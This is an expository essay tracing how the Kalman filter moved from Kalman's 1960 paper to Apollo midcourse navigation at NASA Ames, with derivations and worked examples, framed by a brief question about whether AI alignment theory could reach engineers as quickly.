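# How the Kalman Filter Went from Theory to Apollo in a Few Years, and Whether AI Alignment Could See the Same

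## The lunar navigation problem as NASA had stated it by 1960

The Kalman filter is a procedure for estimating something that keeps changing, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, from a stream of imperfect measurements. Rudolf Kalman, a mathematician at the Research Institute for Advanced Studies in Baltimore, published it in March 1960. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California made the first publicly known application in the early 1960s, according to *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985). They were working out how to navigate a spacecraft to the Moon and back. By November 1961 they had written up a computer simulation of the method, and a version of the filter flew on the Apollo missions later in the decade. Much mathematical theory goes unused for far longer, or is never used at all, which raises the question of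 why this case was quick.

AI alignment is the effort to get AI systems to pursue what their makers and users intend. Some alignment researchers work on agent foundations, which seeks the basic theory of agents, goals and reasoning that alignment may need. AI systems are improving fast, so such theory would have to reach engineers within a few years to be of much use. Kalman's theory reached engineers that quickly, but NASA already had a problem to apply it to and could state that problem with numbers. People disagree about whether any alignment problems can be stated that way yet.

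### The state of a coasting spacecraft

When a spacecraft coasts toward the Moon with its engine off, only gravity changes its course. Three numbers for its position and three for its velocity at any one moment therefore determine its path until the engine next fires. These six numbers are the spacecraft's state. More generally, a system's state is the set of numbers that determines its future, given its laws of motion.

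The crew cannot measure the spacecraft's state directly. They can point a telescope at the Earth and measure angles, but each reading is slightly wrong. Engineers call the random part of the error noise and describe its size by the variance, the average of the squared error over many readings. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the reading. The launch also introduces errors. In the first full Ames report on the problem, *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position*, Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962) assumed that when the rocket released the spacecraft, the errors would have a standard deviation of 1 km in each position coordinate and 1 m/s in each velocity coordinate.

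A navigator also needs to know how the errors go together. Suppose the spacecraft leaves a little too fast. An hour later it is also farther out than planned, so an error in speed now comes with a matching error in position. The covariance of two errors (each with an average of zero) is the average of their product: positive if they tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs. A covariance matrix is the table of all these averages for the six errors in the state. If $\tilde{x}$ is the column of six errors, the true state minus the estimated one, and $E$ means an average over all the flights that might have happened, then

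$$P = E[\tilde{x}\,\tilde{x}^T].$$

The six variances run down the diagonal and the covariances fill the rest. Each covariance appears twice, because the covariance of position with velocity is the same as that of velocity with position, so the table holds 21 distinct numbers instead of 36. The covariances are useful in navigation because they relate errors in position to errors in velocity. A sighting of the Earth depends only on where the spacecraft is, but if the two errors covary, a sighting that improves the estimate of position can also improve that of velocity.

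### What NASA asked for

In the spring of 1959, NASA set up a committee under Harry Goett to coordinate its plans for human spaceflight. Lunar missions were the obvious next step after Mercury, the program to put one man into orbit around the Earth. A spacecraft returning from the Moon has to enter a narrow corridor in the upper atmosphere. If it comes in too high, it skips back out into a long orbit, and the crew may run out of supplies before the next pass. If it comes in too low, heating or deceleration exceeds what the structure can stand. The spacecraft designer Maxime Faget recalled in *The Evolution of Flight Control of the Apollo Mission* that Goett and others feared hitting the corridor might be beyond the guidance technology of the day.

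Goett took the concern to Ames, his former laboratory. In 1959 he challenged Stanley Schmidt, who ran its dynamics analysis branch, to work on navigation for the long middle part of a lunar flight, according to SpaceRef's obituary, *Stanley Schmidt Former NASA Ames Aerospace Engineer Dies* (2015). Schmidt's son told NASA decades later that the Ames engineers had no mathematical solution to start from.

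In April and May 1960 the Space Task Group, the team that ran Mercury, gave headquarters and the other centers a fuller description of the mission, a crewed flight around the Moon and back. The papers it presented survive as NASA's *Guidelines for Advanced Manned Space Vehicle Program* (1960). In *Introduction to Advanced Manned Space Vehicle Program*, Robert Gilruth (1960) gave a first weight budget. The Saturn rocket could send an estimated 15,000 pounds toward the Moon, and his list of components already came to 14,100. That total included 800 pounds for guidance equipment and 6,000 for the engines and propellant for emergencies and course corrections.

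Gilruth also took what he called a definite stand for command on board the spacecraft. Mercury had shown that leaving decisions to the crew simplified the whole system, and on a lunar flight the radio link might weaken just when something unexpected happened. In *Missions, Propulsion and Flight Time*, his colleague Robert Piland sketched a path that would pass the Moon at several thousand miles and return to Earth without a large engine firing. The shortest such trip took about six days, and Piland expected it to make rather severe demands on navigation. In *Command and Communications*, Robert Chilton listed the equipment: telescopes, star trackers and horizon scanners, a propulsion system for small corrections, and a digital computer to do all the flight's navigation calculations. *Chariots for Apollo* records that NASA gave interested companies similar ground rules on 13 September 1960.

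None of this yet required the spacecraft to navigate without help from the ground. By Faget's account, planners in 1959 intended to track the flight from the ground, radio corrections to the crew, and carry enough propellant for a total velocity change of 500 feet per second (about 150 m/s). Chilton still relied on ground stations for position and velocity, and the appendix to NASA's guidelines listed ground tracking as a source of information for controlling the trajectory. Smith and colleagues, however, required a system that worked entirely on board, with its own sensors and computer, so that the crew would be safe if the radio link failed. They left open whether it would be the primary system or a backup, but either way it had to be simple, reliable, light, and accurate enough to complete the mission.

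Smith and colleagues also assumed that the spacecraft would make a few brief corrections and coast in between, because the best-developed rocket engines produced high thrust, which suits them to short bursts at long intervals. Coasting saves fuel, and because the engine is off nearly all the time, it also lets an engineer work out the spacecraft's position and velocity separately from deciding how to correct them. Richard Battin worked on the same problem at the Instrumentation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which became Apollo's first contractor. In *A Statistical Optimizing Navigation Procedure for Space Flight*, Battin (1961) compared the uncertainty in each computed velocity change with the change itself, to decide whether the ratio was small enough to justify restarting the engine.

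Some correction was unavoidable, because small errors at the start of the coast grow enormously. In the sample flight that Smith and colleagues worked through, the spacecraft began about 1.4 km from its planned position, with a velocity about 2 m/s off. Without correction, it would have been 4,528 km from the planned point 3.28 days later, when it was due at its closest approach to the Moon. That miss is nearly as large as the planned clearance of 4,766 km above the surface. In a straight line, a velocity error of 2 m/s would add up to only about 575 km over the same period. The rest of the error comes from gravity, because the outward path is part of a very long ellipse, and a small change in starting speed greatly changes how far such an ellipse reaches.

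### The problem in seven items

For comparing this case with others, a problem specification has seven parts: the unknowns, how they change, how the measurements depend on them, the statistics of the errors, the criterion for a good answer, the limits on resources, and the test of success. All seven were filled in for the flight around the Moon. The weight comes from Gilruth, the landing area from NASA's guidelines, and nearly everything else from Smith and colleagues.

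| Item | Entry for the flight around the Moon |
|---|---|
| Unknowns | Three components of position and three of velocity |
| Laws of change | Free fall under the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun |
| Dependence of measurements on the unknowns | Geometry: the direction of the Earth and its apparent size, as seen from the spacecraft |
| Error statistics | At release, 1 km and 1 m/s per component; in each angle, a random error with a standard deviation between 5 and 200 seconds of arc |
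| Criterion | The smallest expected squared error in the estimated state |
| Resource limits | On-board optics and computer, about 800 pounds for guidance, few and short engine firings |
| Test of success | The distance by which the spacecraft misses its planned points near the Moon and the Earth, and in the end a landing within an area of about ten square miles |

The physical laws governing how a spacecraft's position and velocity change were already known. In the equations that Smith and colleagues used, each coordinate of the acceleration has five terms: the pull of a slightly flattened Earth, the pull of the Moon, the pull of the Sun, and two more terms because the Moon and Sun also pull on the Earth, from whose center they measured the coordinates. They had the strength of the Earth's gravity to seven figures. The Moon's gravity was less certain. Faget credits the later Lunar Orbiter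 probes with greatly improving the value of its strength and providing valuable data on its irregularities, though these matter far more in a low lunar orbit than on a pass at 4,766 km. Smith and colleagues also assumed that no other force acted on the spacecraft while it coasted.

The optics were school geometry. Two angles give the direction of the line from the spacecraft to the Earth. The third, $\gamma$, is half the angle that the Earth's disc fills in the telescope. If $R_0$ is the Earth's radius and $R$ the distance to its center, then

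$$\sin\gamma = \frac{R_0}{R}.$$

Together the three angles fix a position, but the formula shows that they fix it more accurately in some directions than in others. At 50,000 km from the center of the Earth, an error of 20 seconds of arc in the direction of the Earth shifts the calculated position sideways by about 5 km, while the same error in $\gamma$ shifts it along the line of sight by about 38 km. A single set of angles gives no information about velocity, so a navigator has to infer it from how the position changes between sightings, using the laws of motion.

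The error statistics were the least firm of the seven entries. Smith and colleagues had no particular telescope or rocket in mind, so they assumed plausible figures and varied one of them. They treated the errors of successive sightings as independent because a crew would take sightings well apart in time. A telescope mounted slightly askew breaks that assumption, since it gives the same error every time, and they listed the true nature of the launch and instrument errors among the problems still to solve. But the form of the entry was settled, so an engineer who later tested a real sextant would know which numbers to measure.

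Smith and colleagues admitted that the mathematical convenience of squared error was persuasive, but they also had a physical argument for it. The velocity change needed at any moment is, to a good approximation, a linear function of the state: $\Delta v = Lx$, where $L$ is a table of coefficients. The crew has only the estimate $\hat{x}$, so the engine delivers $L\hat{x}$, which is off by $L\tilde{x}$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the error in the estimate. The propellant used for that mistaken part of the velocity change is wasted, and a later correction has to use more to undo it. An estimate with small squared error therefore keeps the waste small.

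The choice of units doesn't affect the best estimate, even though the sum of squares adds square kilometers to squared meters per second. The estimate that minimizes the plain sum of expected squares also minimizes every weighted sum of them. Propellant use is more nearly proportional to the size of a velocity change than to its square, but this matters little if the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, because the same estimate is then also best under a wide range of other penalties that grow with the size of the error.

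Before anything flew, anyone could test an estimation method on a computer. The simulation would pick errors at random, compute the true path, and generate noisy angle measurements from it. The method would receive only those angles, and its estimate could then be compared with the true path to give an error in kilometers.

Only part of this specification was on paper when Kalman's article appeared. NASA's papers from spring 1960 describe the mission, the optics, the computer, the small corrections and the weight limit. The error statistics and the criterion come from the Ames report, which Smith and colleagues finished in November 1961 and presented as a specialization of Kalman's concepts. Kalman's theory seems to have shaped the vocabulary of the specification but mostly not its substance. Smith and colleagues cite a February 1960 report on a program that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory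 in Pasadena used to determine trajectories, and its method used the same criterion. The MIT group had come to the problem from a study of an unmanned flight to Mars. Battin used optical angles, an on-board computer and small velocity corrections, and wrote that he had worked without detailed knowledge of what Schmidt was doing.

### The methods already on the shelf

An engineer working on this problem in 1959 could turn to two bodies of theory. The more recent came from Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who worked on predicting the movement of targets for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. A Wiener filter estimates a signal from a noisy record by taking a weighted average of past readings, with the weights chosen to minimize the expected squared error. The lunar mission needed the same criterion.

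*A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory* (Kailath, 1974) explains that Wiener's 1942 solution assumed a single stream of readings stretching back indefinitely, and required signal and noise to be stationary, meaning that their statistics stay the same over time. A lunar flight breaks each condition. Its record begins shortly after launch, and the crew measures several angles at once. The statistics are also not constant, because the likely deviation from the planned path starts at a kilometer or two and can reach thousands of kilometers by the time the spacecraft nears the Moon.

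The mathematics was awkward even where the assumptions held. Let $K(t)$ be the correlation between values of the signal $t$ seconds apart, and $h(t)$ the weight to give a reading that is $t$ seconds old. For white noise (noise with no correlation from one instant to the next) of unit strength, the best weights satisfy

$$h(t) + \int_0^\infty h(\tau)\,K(t-\tau)\,d\tau = K(t), \qquad t > 0.$$

This is the Wiener–Hopf equation. The unknown $h$ is inside an integral, and the condition $t > 0$, needed because a filter cannot use future readings, makes the equation hard to solve. If the equation held for all $t$, a Fourier transform would reduce it to simple division. Instead, the solver must first use a special technique to split the transform into two factors.

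Mathematicians extended the equation to finite records and changing statistics during the 1950s. The weight on each reading then depended on both the time of the reading and the time of the estimate, and Kailath writes that there was no general method for solving the extended equation. Marvin Shinbrot's was the most useful of the solutions for special cases. It required the correlation between two times to be a finite sum of products, each with one factor for the earlier time and one for the later. Even a solution of this kind would have suited a spacecraft badly, because each new estimate required a new set of weights applied to the whole record of past readings.

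The older theory was least squares, which Gauss apparently used first, in 1795, and Legendre published in 1805. It estimates the unknowns by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted measurements. It can handle statistics that change, and astronomers had long used it. But it was difficult to fit on board, and Smith and colleagues compared three ways of doing so against the step-by-step filter they had built from Kalman's theory.

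The crudest method uses only the minimum data needed to calculate position and velocity. The crew measures the three angles at two different times, computes a position from each set, and computes a velocity from the two positions. This doesn't require a digital computer. With measurement errors of 20 seconds of arc, however, the estimates were about five times worse than the filter's, and nearly as uncertain as assuming that the spacecraft was on its planned path. Smith and colleagues thought the method might serve as a backup if the computer failed.

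A second scheme applies least squares to the angles themselves. The navigator fits a smooth curve through many readings of each angle and then computes a position from the smoothed values. If $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of one reading, $k$ the number of readings and $d$ the degree of the curve, the smoothed angle has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sigma_m \approx \frac{(d+1)\,\sigma_n}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

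The smoothing method's error falls only with the square root of the number of sightings, so high accuracy requires many of them. About two and a half hours into the flight, the filter had reached a precision of about 4.8 km with 20 sightings, each accurate to 20 seconds of arc. The smoothing method, using a straight-line fit, needed 156 sightings to match it. With a telescope ten times less accurate, it needed about 1,300. Taking 156 sightings within the same two hours means one about every 46 seconds. That pace would be hard for a crew to sustain, and errors so close together in time are unlikely to be independent, as the formula assumes. Smith and colleagues attributed most of the difference to prior information. The filter starts from what engineers know about the likely launch errors, which the smoothing method does not use. The filter's advantage therefore depends on the accuracy of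 that knowledge, and the comparison was set up so that the knowledge was correct.

The serious rival was the full method, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was already using. It takes all the sightings together and solves for the state at the start of the coast. Write $y_i$ for the difference between the angles at sighting $i$ and the angles expected on the planned path, $\Phi_i$ for the matrix that carries a small initial deviation forward to that time, $H_i$ for the matrix that converts a deviation of the state into a deviation of the angles, $Q_i$ for the covariance matrix of the sighting errors, and $P_0$ for that of the launch errors. The best estimate of the initial deviation, when the errors of different sightings are independent, is then

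$$\hat{x}_0 = \Big(P_0^{-1} + \sum_i \Phi_i^T H_i^T Q_i^{-1} H_i \Phi_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i \Phi_i^T H_i^T Q_i^{-1}\, y_i .$$

Each sighting counts in proportion to its precision, and the term $P_0^{-1}$ adds the knowledge of the launch that the smoothing method discards. Engineers call this batch processing. It suits a ground station that has a large computer and doesn't need an immediate answer. Two years after the Ames report, Anderson (1963) at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory still described weighted least squares with prior information as one of the formulas in current use for finding spacecraft orbits.

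The crew wants a new estimate after every sighting, so the onboard computer has to run the batch formula again each time. Every run inverts a six-by-six matrix, which is a lot of work for a small computer. If the errors of different sightings are correlated, the separate $Q_i$ merge into one large matrix, which after twenty sightings of three angles is sixty by sixty and may be hard to invert accurately. Engineers could compute the inverses before launch, but each sighting needs a different one, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. If the errors are independent, the computer can keep running totals of the two sums. But the formula uses a linear approximation around an assumed path, and the computer needs the old sightings again to redo the approximation around a better path.

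The batch method did give the right answer. Smith and colleagues proved that it and the filter produce identical estimates when sighting errors are independent. They remarked that common sense already indicated this, since two methods that are optimal under the same criterion and assumptions must agree. Battin derived the step-by-step formula from ordinary least squares alone, though by then he had read Kalman at Schmidt's suggestion. The definition of the best estimate, the physics and the geometry were therefore all old in 1960. The mission still lacked a way to compute that estimate one sighting at a time on a machine small enough to carry.

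## What Kalman's filter computes, step by step

Kalman's filter produces a least-squares estimate one measurement at a time, and its simplest case is a running average. Hampton (1975), in *A Guided Tour of Kalman Filtering*, a tutorial for engineers at the US Naval Weapons Center, starts with someone who measures a constant voltage again and again with a noisy meter. The estimate after $n$ readings is their mean. Nobody has to add up all the readings again when a new one arrives, because

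$$\hat{x}_n = \hat{x}_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(z_n - \hat{x}_{n-1}),$$

where $z_n$ is the new reading and $\hat{x}_{n-1}$ the mean of the earlier ones. If nine readings average 5.0 volts and the tenth is 5.5, the mean rises by a tenth of the difference, to 5.05. The difference in brackets is the residual, the actual measurement minus the one that the current estimate predicts. The weight $1/n$ is the gain. It falls as $n$ grows because the mean of many readings is already accurate, and one more noisy reading can add little to it.

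The Kalman filter has the same form, but it also works when the unknown consists of several numbers that change between measurements, and when each measurement depends on only some of them. It needs a model of the system to do this, and it calculates the gain from covariances instead of a count of readings.

### The model

A state-space model consists of two equations. One describes how the state changes from one measurement to the next, and the other how the measurement depends on the state:

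$$x_n = \Phi\, x_{n-1} + w_{n-1}, \qquad z_n = H x_n + v_n.$$

$x_n$ is the state at step $n$. The transition matrix $\Phi$ carries the state forward by one step, and $H$ converts a state into the measurement a perfect instrument would give. Both equations are linear, so they multiply the numbers in the state by coefficients and add the results, with no squares, products or sines of those numbers. The coefficients may differ from step to step as long as the engineer knows them.

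The term $v_n$ is the instrument's error, and $w_{n-1}$ is a random disturbance to the system. Smith and colleagues had no disturbance term because they assumed that only gravity acted on the coasting spacecraft. Hampton needs one for a radar tracking a vehicle that moves at nearly constant velocity, because wind gusts and irregular engine thrust keep changing the velocity slightly.

The engineer also has to supply the covariance matrices $Q$ of the disturbances and $R$ of the measurement errors. (The batch formula used $Q_i$ for the measurement errors, but most writers keep that letter for the disturbances.) The disturbances and measurement errors must average zero and be uncorrelated with each other and from one step to the next. To start the filter, the engineer must also supply an initial estimate and the covariance matrix $P_0$ of that estimate's errors.

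Kalman published *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* in March 1960. In *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory* (1961), Kalman and Bucy wrote that the approach was new because it combined two well-known ideas. The first was to describe a signal by the system that generates it, using equations like those above, whereas Wiener had used the correlations between the signal's values at different times. The second was a geometrical view of estimation, which leads to the proof that the filter is optimal. Follin and Swerling had worked out similar step-by-step procedures in the 1950s, according to AGARD's *Theory and Applications of Kalman Filtering* (1970), a NATO textbook.

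### The cycle

The filter repeats the same five calculations for each measurement. In the formulas, a raised minus sign marks a prediction that the new measurement has not yet corrected.

The filter begins by predicting the state, which means carrying the last estimate forward:

$$\hat{x}_n^- = \Phi\, \hat{x}_{n-1}.$$

The disturbance drops out because it averages zero. It does make the prediction less certain, however, so the filter also predicts the covariance matrix:

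$$P_n^- = \Phi P_{n-1} \Phi^T + Q.$$

The error in the prediction is the old error, carried forward by $\Phi$, plus the disturbance. Multiplying this error by its own transpose and averaging gives the formula $\Phi P_{n-1} \Phi^T + Q$. The first term spreads existing errors according to the laws of motion, for instance from velocity into position, and the second adds the uncertainty from new disturbances.

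Next, the filter computes the gain:

$$K_n = P_n^- H^T \left(H P_n^- H^T + R\right)^{-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets is the covariance of the residual. Its first part comes from the error in the prediction, and $R$ comes from the instrument. If the state is a single number and the instrument measures it directly, the gain is $p/(p+r)$, where $p$ is the variance of the prediction and $r$ that of the measurement. The gain is 1 for a perfect instrument, so the measurement replaces the prediction, and close to 0 for a very poor one. The running average also fits this formula. If each reading has a variance of 1, the mean of $n-1$ readings has a variance of $1/(n-1)$, so the gain is $1/n$.

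The filter then corrects the state by adding the residual times the gain:

$$\hat{x}_n = \hat{x}_n^- + K_n \left(z_n - H \hat{x}_n^-\right).$$

The gain has a row for every number in the state, so a residual in one angle can correct all six numbers for a spacecraft's position and velocity. Finally, the filter shrinks the covariance matrix to account for what the measurement has contributed:

$$P_n = (I - K_n H)\, P_n^-,$$

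where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The corrected estimate and its covariance matrix are the inputs for the next cycle.

To find the gain, Hampton works out the error covariance for an arbitrary $K$ and then chooses the $K$ that minimizes the sum of the variances. In the case of a single number, the variance after correction is

$$(1-k)^2\, p + k^2\, r.$$

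A larger gain leaves less of the prediction's error in the estimate but adds more of the instrument's error. If $p = 2$ and $r = 1$, ignoring the measurement ($k = 0$) gives a variance of 2, while replacing the prediction with the measurement ($k = 1$) gives a variance of 1. The variance is smallest at $k = 2/3$, where it is also $2/3$.

The formulas for the covariances and the gain do not contain the measured values. An engineer can therefore run them before launch to calculate how accurate the estimates from a proposed schedule of sightings would be, without simulating any readings. The matrix the filter inverts is also small, because its size depends on the number of quantities measured at once, not on the size of the state. Hampton recommends processing measurements one at a time, which turns the inverse into ordinary division. This works directly if the measurement errors are uncorrelated.

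### An example with two numbers

Suppose a spacecraft moves along a straight line. Its state is a position in kilometers and a velocity in meters per second, both counted as deviations from the plan. The crew measures the position every 1,000 seconds. In that time an extra 1 m/s adds exactly 1 km, so the model is

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = 1, \qquad Q = 0.$$

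The starting uncertainty is 1 km in position and 1 m/s in velocity, the values Smith and colleagues assumed for each coordinate at release. The instrument's error has a standard deviation of 1 km, and there are no disturbances. The starting estimate is zero for both numbers, meaning the spacecraft is on its planned path.

After 1,000 seconds the estimate is still zero, but the covariance matrix has changed:

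$$P_1^- = \Phi P_0 \Phi^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the position has doubled, because the error in velocity has added as much uncertainty as there was at the start. The two errors, which were uncorrelated at release, now have a covariance of 1. The variance of the residual is $2 + 1 = 3$, which gives the gain and the new covariance matrix:

$$K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

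If the instrument reads 3 km, the residual is 3 km. The filter then adjusts its position estimate by 2 km and its velocity estimate by 1 m/s.

Least squares gives the same corrections. Three independent errors could have contributed to the 3 km: the error in position at release, the error in velocity accumulated over 1,000 seconds, and the instrument error. All three have the same variance when expressed in kilometers, so assigning 1 km to each gives the smallest sum of squares. Under this assignment, the spacecraft started 1 km ahead and gained another kilometer by flying 1 m/s too fast, so it is now 2 km ahead. The instrument reads 1 km too high.

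Repeating the cycle gives the following values.

| Readings so far | Gain for position | Gain for velocity (m/s per km) | Standard deviation of position (km) | Standard deviation of velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.09 |

Kalman and Bucy solved a continuous version of this problem, taken from Shinbrot, in which a particle leaves a known point at a constant but unknown velocity and a noisy instrument measures its position. They found that the gains tend to zero, so new measurements affect the estimate less and less. This is correct if the velocity really is constant, because an eleventh reading then adds little to the first ten.

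### What the computer has to remember

Between measurements, the computer stores only the latest estimate and its covariance matrix. For a spacecraft with six numbers in its state, it stores 6 numbers for the estimate and 21 for the covariance matrix, however many sightings the crew has taken.

The filter can discard old sightings without losing information, as long as the model is right. The state determines the system's future, apart from new disturbances, so old sightings are useful only for estimating the present state, and the filter has already used them for that. They can't help predict the instrument's next error, because the errors are uncorrelated from one sighting to the next. As a result, the residual is uncorrelated with every earlier measurement. If it were correlated, a navigator could use the earlier measurements to predict part of it, and the filter's prediction would not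 have been the best available. Engineers often call the residual the innovation, because it contains only what is new in the measurement.

A misaligned telescope breaks this assumption. The usual remedy is to add the misalignment to the state as a seventh number and estimate it along with the others, which raises the number of stored values from 27 to 35. Hampton lists gyroscope drift and sensor misalignment among the errors that filters in aircraft navigation systems estimate in this way.

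### Observability

In the two-number example, the standard deviation of the velocity error fell from 1 m/s to 0.09 m/s, even though the crew measured only position. Without the covariance between the position and velocity errors, the gain for velocity would have been zero.

One position reading is not enough to separate the two unknowns, even without noise. A reading of 3 km could come from a spacecraft that started 3 km ahead or from one that is flying 3 m/s too fast. If the next reading is 4 km, the spacecraft must be gaining 1 km every 1,000 seconds. A system is observable if measurements over time determine its whole state in this way. Hampton considers the filter's most important property to be its ability to reconstruct a whole state from noisy measurements of a single quantity. The filter can do this only if the system is observable.

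To test for observability when $\Phi$ and $H$ are constant, one can add up a matrix over $N$ readings:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\Phi^i)^T H^T H\, \Phi^i.$$

This is the sum from the batch formula with the measurement errors left out. The system is observable if $M$ has an inverse for some $N$. In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ after one reading}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \text{ after two.}$$

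The determinant is 0 after one reading, so there is no inverse. After two readings it is 1, so the system is observable. If the instrument measured velocity instead of position, the top row of $M$ would contain only zeros, however many readings the crew took. They could eventually learn the velocity almost perfectly, but they would never know the position better than they did at release.

Kalman and Bucy proved that if a system is observable, the variance of the filter's error stays bounded, even if the state itself drifts without limit. The usual version of Wiener's theory required the signal to have a finite variance. But observability only guarantees that the measurements contain the information needed to estimate the state. If $M$ is barely invertible, a useful estimate can take a great many readings.

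### What the theory proves

If the model and the statistics are right, the filter's estimate has the smallest expected squared error of any linear function of the measurements. Kalman and Bucy give this result for any linear combination of the numbers in the state, so it also covers the velocity change the crew needs, which is approximately such a combination.

The proof treats random quantities with an average of zero as if they were arrows. The length of an arrow is the standard deviation of the quantity, and two arrows are perpendicular if the quantities are uncorrelated. All the estimates that one can make by weighting and adding the measurements form a plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions). The best estimate $\hat{x}$ is the point of this plane closest to the true value $x$, so the line from $\hat{x}$ to $x$ is perpendicular to the plane. In statistical terms, the error of the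 best estimate is uncorrelated with every measurement. For any other linear estimate $u$, Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$E[(x-u)^2] = E[(x-\hat{x})^2] + E[(\hat{x}-u)^2],$$

which is at least as large as the error of $\hat{x}$.

This argument uses only averages and covariances, so the errors can have any distribution. In *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, Uhlmann and Julier (2024) write that the belief that the filter requires Gaussian errors is one of the most common misconceptions about it, and has often led people to choose complicated or improvised alternatives instead. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (2026) obtains the same equations from least squares, without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

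With Gaussian errors the result is stronger, because even a nonlinear method can't have a smaller expected squared error than the best linear one. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) points out that a nonlinear method may do better with other distributions. Suppose the voltmeter's errors are spread evenly between −1 and +1 volt. The mean of 100 readings then has a variance of 1/300. The midpoint between the highest and lowest readings, a nonlinear estimate, has a variance of 1/5,151, about 17 times smaller.

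But if the errors are Gaussian, the midpoint is much worse than the mean, so an engineer has to know the distribution before choosing the midpoint. The Ames engineers had to assume even the variances. For a changing state, the best nonlinear filter can also be much more complex than Kalman's, according to *Goggin's corrected Kalman Filter* (2025).

None of these results applies if the model is wrong. Kalman and Bucy assumed "a sufficiently accurate model" and called that assumption "quite basic". The covariance matrix gives no warning of a bad model, because the filter calculates it from the model without using the measured values. Suppose that in the two-number example the variance of the instrument's error is really 4 instead of 1. After the first reading the filter still puts the variance of the position at $2/3$, but the true value is

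$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times 2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 4 = 2,$$

which is no better than before the reading. The correct gain of $1/3$ would have brought it down to $4/3$.

Kalman and Bucy also expected rounding errors to have rather little effect on the calculation of the covariance matrix. They based this on a theorem that requires disturbances to affect the whole state, directly or through the laws of motion. A coasting spacecraft with no disturbances in its model doesn't meet that condition.

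### Why a recursion suits a digital computer

In the Wiener–Hopf equation, the weights on past readings depend on one another, so the solver has to find them all together. If there is no formula for the solution, a direct way to find the weights on a digital computer is to replace the equation's integral with a sum. For 100 readings, this gives 100 simultaneous equations, which take about 330,000 multiplications to solve by ordinary elimination. If the statistics change over time, the next reading requires a new set of 101 equations. The Kalman filter's cycle takes the same amount of work for the hundredth reading as for the first.

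The 1961 paper shows how the two approaches are related. For continuous measurements, Kalman and Bucy converted the Wiener–Hopf equation into a differential equation for the covariance matrix:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = FP + PF^T + GQG^T - PH^T R^{-1} H P.$$

Here $F$ gives the rate at which the state changes by itself, and $G$ describes how disturbances act on it. The terms with $F$ carry the existing errors forward in time, the term with $Q$ adds uncertainty from disturbances, and the last term subtracts the uncertainty that the measurements remove. Given $P$ at one moment, the right-hand side gives its rate of change, so a computer can work out $P$ a moment later and repeat the calculation. The gain is then $K = PH^T R^{-1}$.

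The equation is nonlinear because its last term contains $P$ twice, and when the matrices vary with time, it rarely has a solution that can be written as a formula. This didn't bother Kalman and Bucy, who called it old-fashioned to consider a problem solved once there was a formula for the answer. They complained that the literature on Wiener's problem was full of formulas that were useless for computation in systems of even moderate size. AGARD explains their choice the same way, saying that digital computers handle differential equations much better than integral equations, so it made sense to leave the work to the computer.

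Wiener's original problem then becomes a special case. With constant statistics and an endless record of past readings, $P$ settles at a fixed value, which one can find by setting $dP/dt$ to zero and solving the algebra that remains. For a single quantity that wanders at random, with disturbances of strength $q$ and measurement noise of strength $r$, the equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = q - \frac{p^2}{r},$$

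and the variance settles at $p = \sqrt{qr}$. Kalman and Bucy also solved a case in which noisy instruments measure both position and velocity. They remarked that the conventional method would have required factoring a two-by-two matrix of functions, which is much harder.

Hampton thought that without the rapid development of digital computers for aircraft, the filter would have been of only academic interest in aerospace. In 1960 the more immediate difficulty for the lunar mission was that the theory covered only linear systems. Gravity varies with the inverse square of distance, and the angles the crew would measure aren't linear functions of position either, so the Ames engineers could not use Kalman's equations as they stood.

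## How engineers at Ames and MIT adapted the theory

Stanley Schmidt's group at Ames had been working on midcourse navigation since 1959, before Kalman's paper came out in March 1960. Kalman visited Ames later that year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rudolf E. Kálmán*. Few engineers had welcomed his work until then. The entry describes skepticism so strong that he had to publish first in a mechanical engineering journal, and SpaceRef reports that other electrical engineers had rejected the work.

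Accounts differ on who arranged the visit. According to SpaceRef's obituary of Schmidt, Kalman invited himself, but Schmidt's son told NASA that his father invited Kalman. Both accounts date from more than fifty years after the event, and the son's dating is imprecise. He placed Kalman's work "a few years earlier", although the paper was less than a year old at the time. In the abstract of their 1985 history, McGee and Schmidt mention only a "fortunate sequence of events". But in both the obituary and the son's account, Schmidt had the problem first and then heard about the theory from Kalman in person.

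According to the obituary, Schmidt realized as he read Kalman's paper that the method could become part of Apollo's navigation system. Song (2016), in *Honoring a legacy algorithm*, writes that NASA researchers had been stuck on how to guide astronauts to the Moon and back and quickly adopted the algorithm. SpaceRef dates the group's first practical application to the summer after the visit, which would be 1961. Smith and colleagues finished their report on 20 November 1961, twenty months after Kalman's paper appeared.

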